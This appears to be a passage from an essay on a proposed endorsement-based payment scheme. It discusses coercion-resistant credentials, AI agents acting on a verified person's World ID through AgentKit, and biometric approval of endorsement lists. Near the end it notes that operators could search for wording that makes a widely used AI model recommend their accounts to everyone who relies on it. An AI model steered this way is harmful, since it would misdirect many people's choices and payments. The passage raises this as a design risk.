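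Coercion is harder to deal with than renting because the victim may be afraid to go to the office. Ford and his colleagues designed a voter registration system, TRIP, to try to solve this problem for elections. A voter goes alone into a booth and prints one real credential and some fake ones. The fakes appear to work, but votes cast with them don't count. She can give a fake to a violent husband and keep the real one hidden.

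HumaneRank could protect endorsements in this way but not payments, because the husband would notice that no money was arriving. He could also let his wife keep the credential and take the income from their joint bank account, as he could with any other benefit.

### Agents with a person's credential

World now lets people lend their credential to software. Its AgentKit tools, first released in March 2026, connect an AI agent to a verified World ID. When the agent visits a website, it presents a signed message from its digital wallet. The website looks up the wallet in a register called AgentBook and gets an anonymous code for the person behind the agent. AgentLair (2026), an email service for agents, planned to use AgentKit to give each agent linked to a verified person three free emails before charging it.

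All agents that belong to the same person lead back to the same code, so a website can set one limit for all of them. World demonstrated this by offering 500 hats, at most one per verified human. Agents found the shop, applied the discount and placed the orders. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reports that using more agents didn't get anyone more hats. The demonstration shows that the counting works, but it doesn't test whether people would hire strangers to get around the limit, because few would do that for a second hat.

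HumaneRank could count the same way. If Ada had 50 agents, they would share one account and one restart share. This would stop agents from posing as additional people, but it would not stop an agent from filling in Ada's endorsements for her, since AgentKit exists to let agents act on a person's behalf.

*AI agents need authenticated delegation* calls for explicit records of what people have authorised their agents to do, and for agents to identify themselves as AI. HumaneRank could use such records to reject endorsements submitted by agents or give them less weight. But Ada could get around the rule by asking her agent for a list and typing in the names herself.

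### Whether a person made the choice

Gervais (2026) argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that biometric checks should tie a person's deliberate approval to a specific action. In HumaneRank, Ada's phone could show her ten names and the share each would receive, and she could approve that exact list by looking into the camera. This would stop an agent from changing the list afterwards and give her a chance to notice that Ben was missing. But it would prove only that she was there and agreed. Many people approve long contracts without reading them, and they could easily do the same with a monthly list of endorsements.

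No check can establish that a judgement was the endorser's own, and it isn't always clear what that would mean. For example, an AI assistant might remind a forgetful man that his neighbour drove him to hospital three times last month. He might then endorse her with good reason, and his endorsement would be more accurate than if he had relied on his memory.

Suggestions become a problem when millions of people accept them from the same source. If half the participants in the running example, with average payments, let assistants built on one AI model choose for them, that model would direct $425 million a month. Any bias in the model would affect all these endorsements in the same way. Operators would also have less need to befriend people one at a time, because they could look for wording that makes the model recommend their accounts and use it on everyone who relies on that model. A verified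 human would still have approved each resulting endorsement.

The strictest remedy would be to have people make their endorsements in a supervised booth, without a phone. At three minutes per person, a million people would need 50,000 booth-hours a month, or 250 booths each open for 200 hours. The fund could afford that. The larger cost would be people's time, which would come to $20 million a month if each visit took an hour, including travel, and people valued that hour at $20. An operator could no longer submit endorsements for the people he had hired, and a browser assistant could no longer fill in the form. But participants could still memorise ten names that another person or an AI had given them before they arrived.
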